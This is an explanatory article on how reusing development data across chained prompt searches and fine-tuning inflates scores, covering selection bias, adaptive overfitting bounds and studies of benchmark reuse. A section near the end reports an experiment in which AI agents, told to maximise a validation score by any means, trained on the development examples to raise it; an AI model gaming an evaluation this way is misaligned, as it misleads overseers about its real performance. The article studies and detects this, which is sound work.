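# Data splits and validation reuse when prompt optimisation and fine-tuning are chained

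## The chained pipeline and what its data splits are for

Developers who build a product on a language model usually adjust the prompt, and sometimes they fine-tune the model as well. Software can now do both in sequence. It searches for good prompts, runs the model on examples with those prompts, and fine-tunes the model on the best results. Each step needs examples with known answers to show which version is better. These examples take time to write, so developers often use the same few hundred at every step. After enough reuse, a high score on them is weak evidence that the system will do well on new questions.

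Data splits are the standard protection. A developer divides the examples into groups before work begins and assigns each group one purpose. When several tuning steps follow one another, a group can easily end up being used for a second and a third purpose without anyone deciding this.

### Prompts, weights and metrics

A prompt is the text a developer puts around a user's request before sending it to the model. It usually contains instructions ("answer from the manual, in one short phrase") and often a few worked examples, called demos.

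A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what text it produces from a given input. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs paired with desired outputs, and a training program adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model is more likely to produce outputs of that kind. It is harder to tell from the weights which examples shaped them than to read a prompt and see what it contains.

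DSPy, a widely used open-source framework for building and tuning such systems, offers about a dozen tuning programs. Its selection guide, *Optimizers*, groups them by whether they change instructions, demos or weights. Prompt changes work with any model, including one available only as an online service. Fine-tuning costs more and needs a model whose weights the developer can alter, so the guide recommends leaving it until prompt changes stop helping. By the time fine-tuning starts, a prompt search has usually already used the labelled examples.

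All of these programs need a metric, an automatic score that stands in for what the developer wants. DSPy's *Metrics* describes it as a function that takes an example and the system's output and returns a number. For short answers, the function can be as simple as an exact comparison with a reference answer. For long ones, it may be a small language-model program that checks several properties of the output. The tuning software optimises only this number, so a metric that rewards the wrong behaviour will produce a system that behaves that way.

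### Three jobs for labelled data

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using training data. Developers compare candidate prompts, model versions or whole systems on development data, which many papers call validation data. They keep test data out of every tuning decision and score the finished system on it once, to report the result. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (Silver, 2026) calls this a golden rule "followed by approximately no one", since a disappointing result makes it very tempting to change something and run the test again.

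The European Union's AI Act draws much the same lines in law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Validation data is used to evaluate the trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process". Testing data provides an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. Only the definition of testing data includes the word "independent", and the Act allows the validation set to be part of the training set. Because the definitions depend on how data is used, a file named "validation" becomes training data if a developer fine-tunes on it.

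That is a sensible way to read any account of a tuned system, because the names of the splits vary. DSPy's guidance uses "development set" for the examples a developer uses to explore the task at the start, and "validation set" for a subset of the training set that some tuning programs require. According to the same guidance, 30 training examples can bring substantial value, but developers should aim for at least 300. With so few examples, setting aside a separate group for each step leaves little data for each, so reusing examples can look sensible.

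A held-out split is any group of examples that a particular stage did not use. For example, a split can be held out from fine-tuning even if the developer used every question in it to pick the prompt.

### A running example

A hypothetical company that sells household appliances wants a system to answer customers' questions from its product manuals. Staff write 1,000 questions with short reference answers, shuffle them, and assign 600 to training, 200 to development and 200 to test. A string-matching program grades the system's answers. It lowercases the system's answer and the reference answer, removes punctuation and stray spaces, and marks the answer right only if the two strings are then identical. Before any tuning, the system answers 140 of the 200 development questions correctly, or 70%. Each development question is worth half a percentage point.

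One question is how long the descaling cycle on a coffee machine takes, and the reference answer is "25 min". If the system replies "25 minutes", the grader marks it wrong, although most customers would be happy with that answer.

### The chain, step by step

*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) proposed alternating between optimising prompts and fine-tuning weights, a method it called BetterTogether. DSPy includes this method as a tool, and the developer sets the order with a short string such as "p -> w -> p", which means prompt, then weights, then prompt again. For the appliance company, the full chain would run as follows.

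1. The company begins with a plain prompt, and a search program generates alternatives. It may ask a language model to reword the instructions, or try different sets of demos. Some search programs, GEPA among them, also pass written comments on earlier failures to the model that proposes the next wording. The system answers labelled questions under each candidate prompt, the grader scores the answers, and the best-scoring prompt survives.

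2. The system then works through labelled questions under the winning prompt, and the software records each run: the question, the manual passages, the model's reasoning and its answer. Such a record is a trace.

3. The grader scores the traces, and the software discards those with wrong answers. This is trace filtering. Staff wrote only short reference answers, so the surviving traces supply something the company did not have before, namely worked reasoning to train on. The grader compares final answers only, so a trace that reaches "25 min" by misreading the manual survives too.

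4. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce text like the surviving traces. DSPy describes its own program for this as distilling a prompted program into weight updates: behaviour that used to depend on the prompt moves into the model.

5. During fine-tuning the software saves copies of the weights at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint. Later checkpoints are not always better, so the company scores several and keeps one.

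6. The tuned model may respond best to a different prompt from the one that suited the original, so the company may go back to step 1 and search again.

Newer systems follow the same pattern with more parts. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates fine-tuning on accepted traces with a search over the prompt and the code around the model, which controls matters such as how tool results reach the model and when it stops. Each phase has its own data. In the question-answering experiment, fine-tuning uses 18,946 questions, the search scores candidate prompts and code on 256, and 700 more form the test set. But the last line of the published algorithm returns the pairing of model and code with the best accuracy on the test set. This step uses the 700 questions as a development set, even though the earlier phases kept their data separate.

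The appliance company could economise much further. At its starting accuracy, running the system on the 600 training questions would yield about 420 usable traces. Running it on the 200 development questions as well would add about 140, a third more training material for no extra labelling. Suppose the company does this and also uses the development questions for every comparison:

| Stage | 600 training questions | 200 development questions | 200 test questions |
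|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | Supply demos | Score every candidate prompt | Not used |
| Trace filtering and fine-tuning | Supply traces | Supply traces | Not used |
| Checkpoint selection | Not used | Score every checkpoint | Not used |
| Second prompt search | Supply demos | Score every candidate prompt again | Not used |
| Final report | Not used | Not used | Score the finished system once |

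As the third column shows, the pipeline uses the same 200 questions to help choose the prompt, then to train the model, and then to evaluate that model. This reuse is a problem, even though no single row looks unreasonable on its own.

### Content and choice

DSPy's tuning programs return a new copy of the system each time they run and leave the original unchanged, so a developer can compare several runs without the settings from one affecting another. But copying the system doesn't remove what the company's development questions have already contributed to the prompt or the weights. Leakage between stages means that information about evaluation examples reaches a later stage through a prompt, a trace, a weight or a choice. It happens in two ways.

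Content leakage happens when a question or its answer enters the prompt or the training data. For example, the trace about the descaling cycle might go into the fine-tuning file, or a search program might read a failed development question and add "descaling takes 25 min" to the instructions. A developer can check for content leakage by searching the prompt and the training file for development questions, although a simple search will miss paraphrases.

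On the choice route, scores on the development questions decide which candidates survive, though nothing is copied from the questions. Some candidates survive because they happen to suit those questions. Silver showed how little trace this leaves by rewording one planning prompt until it did well on ten tasks and another until it did badly on the same ten. Neither prompt quotes any of the tasks, and Silver doubts that a reviewer could tell from the wording how much the prompts had been adjusted.

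An automated search repeats such choices many times, and each one shapes the next. *SPLICE* (2026), for example, evolves prompts over successive rounds. Validation scores determine which prompts become parents of the next round, and the model that proposes new prompts also receives the parent prompt's score. Random variation in those scores therefore influences which prompts the search ever tries.

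The two routes can carry very different amounts of information. Picking the best of 50 prompts that the company wrote beforehand conveys at most log₂ 50 bits about the development set, a little less than six yes-or-no answers. A list of which of the 200 questions a prompt got right can convey up to 200 bits, and the questions and answers themselves contain far more. But a long search involves many choices, and the total grows with each one.

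Many tuning methods use both routes at once. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) keep separate sets for feedback, validation and testing. Their method uses validation accuracy to choose which prompt to return, which is the choice route. From the second round on, it also uses the content route, because the model that rewrites the prompt receives the validation questions whose outcome changed after the last edit, along with the system's responses and the correct answers. Mitra and Mahmud therefore treat the validation score as a tuning measure and report test performance separately.

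When prompt optimisation is followed by fine-tuning, the chosen prompt shapes the fine-tuning data. The company might keep all development questions out of its fine-tuning file and train only on traces from the 600 training questions. The prompt that produced those traces would still have been chosen for its score on the 200 development questions. Any habits it introduced into the answers, including those that helped only by luck on those 200 questions, would be in the traces and then in the weights.

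### Two ways a higher score can mislead

Suppose the development score has gone up by the time the company finishes the chain. The system may be better at answering customers, but the score could also have risen for two other reasons, which need different remedies.

The system may have overfitted to these particular 200 questions. Perhaps the development set has, by chance, an unusual number of questions about coffee machines, and the winning prompt helps with those but slightly worsens the answers to everything else. Or perhaps the fine-tuned model has memorised some of the answers. In either case, the system would score lower on a different 200 questions from the same staff, and the untouched test set would reveal this.

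The system may instead have picked up a shared quirk, a regularity of the data or the grader that raises the metric on every split from the same source without improving the answers. The staff copied their reference answers from the manuals, which always print "min" rather than "minutes". A prompt that asks for the manuals' abbreviations will score higher on both the development and test questions, because the same staff copied both sets of reference answers from the same manuals and the same string-matching program grades both splits. The company can follow every rule about test data and still report a gain that no customer would notice. To detect this, it needs something from outside the 1,000 questions, such as real customers' queries or a person who judges whether the answers are correct.

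Whether a regularity counts as a quirk depends on what the developer wanted. If the company needed answers in the manuals' notation, for example to fit a small display on the appliance, learning to write "min" would be an improvement, and the string-matching grader would correctly reward it.

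## How picking the best score makes the score too high

Selection alone can push up a development score, because every score contains some luck and a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep the luckiest candidate. The reported score is then higher than the same candidate would get on new questions from the same source. How much higher depends on the number of questions and candidates, and on whether earlier scores influenced which candidates the search tried later.

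### How much luck one comparison contains

Suppose an employee at the appliance company rewrites the starting prompt, and the new version is exactly as good as the old one over the long run. The two prompts will still differ on individual questions. Say one is right and the other is wrong on 40 of the 200 development questions, or 20%.

Since the prompts are equally good, each of those 40 questions is like a coin toss. The new prompt wins 20 on average, but the split is seldom even. The standard deviation of wins minus losses is √40, or about 6.3 questions, which is 3.2 percentage points on a set of 200. A rewrite that makes the prompt no better will therefore often score about three points higher or lower than the original, with either equally likely.

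The general calculation uses the new prompt's score minus the old prompt's on each question, which is +1, 0 or −1. If s is the standard deviation of these differences across questions, their average over n questions has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of s/√n. For two equally good prompts under right-or-wrong grading, s is the square root of the disagreement rate. Here s is √0.2, or about 0.447, so the standard error is 0.447/√200, which is again 3.2 points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same disagreement rate to calculate how small a real improvement a test can detect.

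Scoring both prompts on the same questions removes a lot of noise, because questions with the same result under both prompts cancel out. If the company scored each prompt on a separate random set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points.

### The best of twenty

Suppose a search program produces 20 rewrites, none of them truly better or worse than the starting prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score. That rewrite will almost certainly show a gain, even though the average rewrite will show none.

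To see how large the gain should be, assume that the chance errors follow a normal distribution. The probability that one candidate's error exceeds t standard errors is then at most e^(−t²/2). Among k candidates, the expected number that exceed it is at most k times as large. That product falls to one when t equals √(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the luckiest candidate should seldom land far beyond that point. Multiplying by the standard error gives the approximation that Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*:

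apparent gain of the winner ≈ (s/√n) · √(2 ln k)

For the company, √(2 ln 20) is about 2.45, and multiplying that by the standard error of 3.16 points gives about 7.7 points. This approximation is too high when k is small. The exact expected maximum of 20 independent normal draws is 1.87 standard errors, or about 5.9 points. The company would see its score rise from 70% to about 76% because of noise alone. If the starting prompt's true accuracy is 70%, the winner would still get 70% on new questions.

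| Equally good candidates | Gain by the formula (points) | Exact expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 11.8 | 10.2 |

The first 20 candidates cause most of the inflation, and going from 20 to 1,000 adds only about four points. Adding development questions reduces the inflation slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The company would need 800 questions to halve it.

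The company tried 20 prompts, and the best of 20 should be expected to gain about 12 questions by chance. Yet that gain would look convincing to anyone who saw only the winning prompt. It means that, of the 40 questions that either the winner or the starting prompt got right, but not both, the winner got 26 and the starting prompt got 14. A fair coin gives 26 or more heads in 40 tosses about 4% of the time, so the winner would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

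The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Real prompt searches produce many near-copies, which tend to be lucky on the same questions, so 20 prompts may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Giummarra and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide and also checked it by simulation. They took the per-question differences from real tuning runs, shifted them to average zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of k simulated candidates, repeating this 20,000 times. One run of SkillOpt, a program that edits a file of written advice for the model, scored 20 candidates on 50 questions. For that run, the formula gave 8.3 points and the simulated median was 6.2. For a GEPA run with 9 candidates and 100 questions, the figures were 3.8 and 2.6. The two runs reported gains of 6.0 and 1.3 points, both below the simulated medians, so luck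 alone could easily have produced those gains.

The bias is also smaller when the candidates differ in quality. If one of the 20 rewrites were truly 12 points better than the rest, it would usually win, and its score would be roughly right. An inflated score doesn't mean the company chose badly. In the example with 20 equal prompts, the company loses nothing by switching to the winner, but it overestimates its gain and may spend money on fine-tuning or release the system to customers because of those six points.

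### Two hundred random answer sheets

The candidates discussed so far all existed before anyone saw a score. In a real search, later candidates depend on earlier results, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as a separate problem from testing many models: if a developer designs a second model after seeing the first one's score, the test set has already influenced the second model.

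This can be much worse. In an extreme example, a person answers 200 yes/no questions without knowing anything about them or ever learning which individual answers are right.

1. The person fills in 200 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, and receives each sheet's total score. The scores cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of the 200 sheets scores about 60%.

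2. Wherever a sheet scored below half, the person reverses every answer on it, so a sheet that scored 47% now scores 53%. After this step the average sheet scores about 52.8%.

3. The person makes one final sheet by majority vote. For each question, it gives whichever answer most of the 200 adjusted sheets give.

The final sheet scores about 79%. On any one question, an average of 105.6 of the 200 votes are now correct, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The majority is wrong only if the count falls below 100, which is 0.8 standard deviations below the average and happens about 21% of the time.

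On new questions, the same vote scores 50%, because each sheet's answers there are also coin tosses, and reversing them leaves them random. The 29-point gain exists only on these 200 questions, and the person got it from just 200 total scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack in *The Ladder*, though their version discards the below-half sheets instead of reversing them. The paper considers machine-learning competitions like those run by Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels determined the public score. The attack moved that score well away from chance, while the final submission was still a random guess on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent this, because the attack works even when the reported scores are off by up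 to 1/√n, which is about seven percentage points for 200 questions.

Only the last step in the attack is adaptive, since the person could write all 200 random sheets before seeing any score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) make the same observation about a related attack in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Its queries are independent of one another, and only the final answer depends on the scores. A developer can therefore inflate a score a lot without going through many rounds of checking scores and making revisions.

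A score can also come out too high when an analyst uses a reasonable-sounding method and has no intention to cheat. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an analyst who has n records with d measurements each, all pure noise. The analyst checks whether each measurement's average in the sample is above or below zero, then uses those signs to combine the measurements into one model. The model's objective is an average correlation. Its true value is zero, but its expected value in the sample is √(2/π)·√(d/n), which is about 0.8 when d equals n.

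An older example, a simulation that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983, resembles the chained pipeline more closely. An analyst keeps only the variables that look significant in a data set, then fits a regression on them with the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even when none exist. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) cite this result in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* to demonstrate what goes wrong when two steps share their data. Either step might be sound on fresh data, but here the selection step picks out chance correlations and the regression then measures them in the same data.

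A prompt search does not usually take a vote over answer sheets, but it may ask a model to combine instructions from several high-scoring prompts, and each of those instructions will have survived partly by luck. A prompt controls individual answers much less than a vote does, so a jump of 29 points indicates what is possible but is not a forecast for the appliance company.

### Why adaptive error grows so much faster

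For candidates fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a score can stray. The probability that one candidate's score on n questions differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k candidates, the probability that at least one strays that far is at most k times as large. This adding up of separate failure probabilities is known as a union bound. Setting the total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin that covers every candidate at once:

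margin = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 200 questions and a 5% failure probability, the margin is 9.6 points for a single candidate, 12.9 for 20, 15.0 for 200 and 18.4 for 20,000. These figures are larger than the 5.9 points calculated earlier because they cover 95% of cases rather than the average case and apply to each candidate's own accuracy rather than its difference from the starting prompt. Apart from constants, the margin for k candidates and n questions is proportional to √(log k / n), so going from 200 to 20,000 candidates adds only 3.4 points.

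The majority vote gains far more than picking the best sheet because it combines the luck of all the sheets instead of using the luck of one. After the reversals, each sheet is more likely to be right than wrong on each question by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Over k sheets, these small advantages sum to something proportional to k/√n, while the random scatter in the number of correct votes grows only as √k. The ratio of the two is proportional to √(k/n). With 1,000 sheets instead of 200, the best single sheet would score about 61% and the vote about 96%.

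Feldman and colleagues describe the step from √(log k / n) to √(k/n) as "an exponential loss in k". Dwork and colleagues point out that if an analyst fixes the queries in advance, the number of examples needed for accurate answers grows with the logarithm of the number of queries. If the analyst chooses them adaptively and receives exact averages each time, it can grow in direct proportion, so ten times as many queries may need ten times as many examples.

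Adding noise to the scores or restricting what the developer sees, as the Thresholdout method does, can improve on this considerably. But Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries, provided that a standard cryptographic assumption holds and the data have enough dimensions. If the queries were fixed in advance, a number exponential in n could be answered accurately. Their proof constructs an analyst who uses the answers to identify the hidden examples one at a time, with about n² queries for each. Once the analyst knows nearly the whole data set, they can easily choose a query for which it gives a misleading answer. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) soon lowered the limit to roughly n².

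For 200 examples, n² is 40,000 and n³ is 8 million, and the proofs assume an adversary who already knows the true distribution of the data. A company tuning prompts is unlikely to come close to these conditions. The majority vote is the more relevant warning because it needs only 200 scores.

### Three sources of error

Sun and colleagues distinguish three ways a tuning run can accept a change that brings no real improvement. They study AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score, but the same distinctions apply to a chain of prompt searches and fine-tuning.

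Within-round selection is the effect already seen with the 20 rewrites. The search compares several candidates at once and keeps the best, whose score is probably too high. If all 20 rewrites were worthless and the company ran an independent 5% significance test on each, at least one would pass about 64% of the time.

The chance of accepting at least one worthless rewrite grows with each round of testing. Even if the company tried only one worthless rewrite per round and collected fresh questions each time, a 5% false-positive rate would give it about a 40% chance of accepting at least one over ten rounds. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one appears linked.

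Adaptive dependence comes from reusing the questions. The winner of round one won partly because it happened to suit these 200 questions. The round-two rewrites are based on that winner, so they start with some of the same chance fit, which raises their scores when they are tested on the same questions.

Standard corrections for multiple comparisons deal with selection within a round and repeated testing. The simplest, Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 candidates, the company would require a result that coin flips would produce less than 0.25% of the time. A rewrite would then have to win at least 30 of its 40 disagreements, a gain of ten points, and the typical lucky winner, with 26 wins, would fail. For ten rounds of 20 candidates, there would be 200 tests, and a rewrite would need 32 wins, a gain of 12 points.

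The correction requires each candidate to be independent of the questions used to test it, but the tests need not be independent of one another. Suppose the person with the coin-toss sheets corrects for all 201 sheets, including the final vote. The margin from the previous formula is then 15 points. The vote scored 79%, so the person would conclude that its true accuracy is at least 64%, when it is actually 50%. The correction included only the sheets that the person scored, but different scores would have led the person to produce a different final sheet. It needed to include every final sheet that could have resulted.

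### Counting everything that could have happened

That idea leads to a bound that holds for adaptive searches as well. Suppose a tuning procedure looks at the development set and ends with one of M possible outcomes, where an outcome is a prompt, a checkpoint or a whole system. Someone must be able in principle to list all M without looking at the development set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score of the final outcome on the n questions differs from its true accuracy by at most:

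√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

This is the margin for k fixed candidates, with M in place of k. Dwork and colleagues prove the general version in one line. The procedure can end with a misleading outcome only if at least one of the M outcomes on the list is misleading. If each is misleading with probability at most β, the probability that any of them is misleading is at most Mβ. This bound holds however greedily the procedure chooses, because it allows for the worst choice.

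The fewer different results a search could have produced by reacting to the development set, the closer its final score must be to the true score. The bound is about description length because M can be measured in bits. If b yes-or-no answers are enough to describe everything the search learned from the set, M is at most 2^b. The model that writes the candidates can make random choices or read the separate training questions without raising M, as long as neither the choices nor the questions depend on the development set.

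For the 200 questions and a 5% failure probability, the bound gives the following margins:

| What the development set reveals | Possible outcomes (M) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since there is one fixed prompt | 1 | 9.6 |
| Which of 20 fixed prompts scored best | 20 | 12.9 |
| The winner in each of ten rounds of 20 prompts | 20^10 | 29 |
| Whether each of 200 random sheets scored below half | 2^200 | 60 |
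| The exact scores of 200 candidates | Up to 201^200 | Over 100 |

A Bonferroni count of 200 is too low for the ten-round search. The company scores only 200 prompts, but any of the 20 prompts in a round could win, and each winner leads to a different next round. The search could have ended with any of about ten trillion prompts, and counting all of them raises the margin from 15 points to 29. For the coin-toss sheets, the bound allows an error of up to 60 points, well above the actual error of 29.

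In the last row, the margin is wider than the whole scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true for many ordinary searches, because they depend on every candidate's exact score. A search that also uses the content route has even more possible outcomes. Methods such as the Ladder and REUSE limit the number of possible outcomes by releasing less information.

The bound allows for a search that reacts to every accident in the data in the most damaging way. Most searches do not, so a wide margin does not mean that a large error has occurred. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) compared worst-case bounds for noisy answers with the error an analyst could actually cause. On 5,000 examples, a strategy with a single adaptive query came within a factor of 2.5 of their best bound for one method, so a determined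 analyst can get close to the limit. For more ordinary sequences of queries, they found that such bounds were often far too pessimistic.

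## When reusing a held-out set does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and those who looked for harm from this found little, although worst-case theory allows very large errors after a few hundred scores. Hundreds of published results come from the same 50,000 photographs in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and each research group could see which earlier designs had scored well. If that work had resembled the majority vote over coin-toss sheets, much of the reported progress would not have carried over to new photographs.

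### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, drawing new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. Existing models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet one.

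These drops in accuracy don't follow the pattern expected from overfitting. Reuse should hurt the newest models most, because their designers had seen the most earlier scores, but newer models lost less and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, an older VGG network fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, while the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its lead grew from 5.4 points on the old images to 10.6 on the new ones. Across all models, each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. For ImageNet the figure was 1.1.

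Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, selecting images by how often crowd workers judged that they showed their category. Models averaged 2.1 points above their original scores on the set with the clearest photographs and 11.8 points below on the set that best matched the original's level of agreement among workers, a difference of about 14 points due to a decision about data cleaning.

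They could have missed one kind of overfitting. If reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking and the slopes would have been the same. To rule this out, they needed unused examples from exactly the same source as the reused ones.

Kaggle usually shuffles a competition's test examples and divides them into a public and a private part. The leaderboard shows scores on the public part only. Entrants don't know which examples are public, and they learn their private score when the competition ends. The public part works as a development set and the private part as an untouched test set.

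Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy, and in 33 of those the two scores rose together almost one for one. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four largest competitions showed a deviation of about one point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher. Large gaps were more common among the top submissions than chance would predict, so there was probably some overfitting, but it was small. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a similar pattern in later data, with public and private scores generally moving in parallel and a few competitions showing large differences.

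The exceptions are more relevant to the appliance company than the rule. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of them to very small test sets or non-random splits. One exception had 209 public and 209 private examples, close to the company's 200 and 200. With so few examples, a gap between the public and private scores may come from noise as well as overfitting, but either way the public score was a poor guide to the private one.

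### Why the damage stays small

One explanation is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models' errors were independent. Like near-copies of a prompt, models with similar errors provide fewer independent chances for a lucky score.

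Automated searches produce even more similar models. Mania and colleagues ran an automated search for good network designs on CIFAR-10, and the 20 highest-scoring designs agreed on 97.6% of images. If the company's 20 rewrites disagreed with the starting prompt on only 5% of the questions instead of 20%, the luckiest one's average gain would fall from 5.9 points to 3.0.

Similarity between models also makes the guarantees less pessimistic. With 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues reach 100 million by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent. They think the true number is probably higher still,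 because real models also share errors on the hard images. The number matters because an adaptive search has many possible outcomes, and the guarantee has to cover them all.

Overfitting to a held-out set is also harder when each question has more possible answers. Random guesses get about half of yes/no questions right, but only about one image in a thousand when there are 1,000 categories, so their total score gives very little information about the correct labels. Feldman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of scores needed to reach a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They then deliberately tried to overfit to ImageNet, using an existing model to narrow down the likely labels. Their best attempt gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores, which a developer would be unlikely to do by accident.

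The company's questions may have less of this protection than they seem to, even though an answer can be any short phrase. Feldman and colleagues advise counting only the answers that are still plausible given everything already known. On the descaling question, the model may already have found the right duration, with only the choice between "25 min" and "25 minutes" left to settle. That leaves two plausible answers, as in the coin-toss example.

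A third explanation is that successful strategies can usually be described briefly. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine an expert who knows the field thoroughly but fell asleep when the test data were created, and ask how much this expert would need to be told to rebuild a given model. If a few familiar choices are enough, the model cannot contain much information about the test examples, however many scores its designers looked at. The bound from the previous section then applies to the short description instead of the whole history of the search.

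### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran a version of this thought experiment with AI agents, which can start with no memory of earlier work. Their eight tasks included tabular data, image classification, sentiment analysis, image generation, language modelling and predicting which of two replies people prefer. The development sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) for language modelling. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

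1. An explorer agent edits a training program, trains a model and submits it for scoring on the development set. It sees only the score, decides what to try next, and continues for up to several hundred rounds.

2. Whenever the explorer reaches a new best score, another agent reads its notes and code and condenses the strategy into at most 32 tokens.

3. A fresh agent receives those 32 tokens and the training data. It cannot see the development set, the explorer's code or its notes. It trains a model by following the description, and the experimenters score that model on the development set.

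Bertran and colleagues' explorers trained 41 separate models that each set a new best score. For 38 of the 41, the rebuilt model matched the explorer's score or came within 5% of it. Two of the misses were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, where the short description left out details that mattered. On six of the tasks, the experimenters also gave fresh agents no description. Those agents did only about as well as the explorer had in its first round, so the descriptions did convey how to make the later improvements.

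In another experiment, the explorers learned only a single bit after each submission, which was whether the model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, their models did at least as well on untouched test data as those from explorers that saw numerical scores. On the five classification tasks, development and test accuracy differed by no more than 1.9 points.

The 5% margin in the rebuilding experiment is generous. It allows the rebuilt version of a model with 94% accuracy to be 4.7 points worse, so a few points gained by luck could go unnoticed. The direct comparison with test data is stronger evidence. The explorers that saw numerical scores had very similar development and test results throughout, on all eight tasks.

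### When the agents could read the examples

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the same kind of agent overfit. They let the explorers open the development examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On five tasks they also shrank the development set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and two of those tasks had deliberately wrong labels in the training and development data.

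On every task, agents discovered they could train on the development examples. Some fine-tuned a model on them, and others mixed them into the training data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the development score was more than 10% better than the test score.

Fresh agents again tried to rebuild each result, this time from 128 tokens. If a model scores well because it trained on the development answers, an agent without those answers should not be able to match it. The rebuilt models fell more than 5% short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64, so a test using that threshold would have detected every overfitted checkpoint, with six false alarms.

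However, the experiment counted only large gaps as overfitting. It measured each gap relative to the score on new questions, so a prompt that scores 76% on the development set and 70% on new questions has a gap of 8.6%. The company's six-point lucky gain would therefore not have counted as overfitting.

The stress test changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. But agents also trained on the development set in the three tasks where it kept its full size and original labels. Using a large set does not prevent this harm if the tuning process can train on its contents.

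### What tuning on test data gains now

A more ordinary form of misuse is choosing a model's settings by its test score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the advantage this gives by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, then picked one winner by development score and another by test score. The advantage is the difference between the two winners' test scores.

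| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gain, by type of model (points) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | about 11,000 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | about 1,760 | 0.20–0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | about 740 | 0.72–1.56 | 41% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | about 510 | 1.26–2.81 | 26% |

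Tuning on the test set often gave no better result than tuning on the validation set, because the same model scored best on both. When one configuration is clearly better than the others, luck has little influence on the choice. The gains from tuning on the test set were largest on the small language tasks, where scores are noisier.

For CIFAR-10, Fregonara and colleagues also scored the winning models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models tuned on development data averaged 86.16% and those tuned on test data 86.12%. The test-tuned models lost their advantage on the new images, but they were not noticeably worse.

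Across all five benchmarks, choosing settings by test score gave less than a tenth of the improvement available from training on the test set. On RTE, for example, the small language model DistilBERT scored 59.1% when its settings were tuned on development data and 61.9% when they were tuned on test data. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models on the RTE test examples, the best model of each type scored at least 99.8%.

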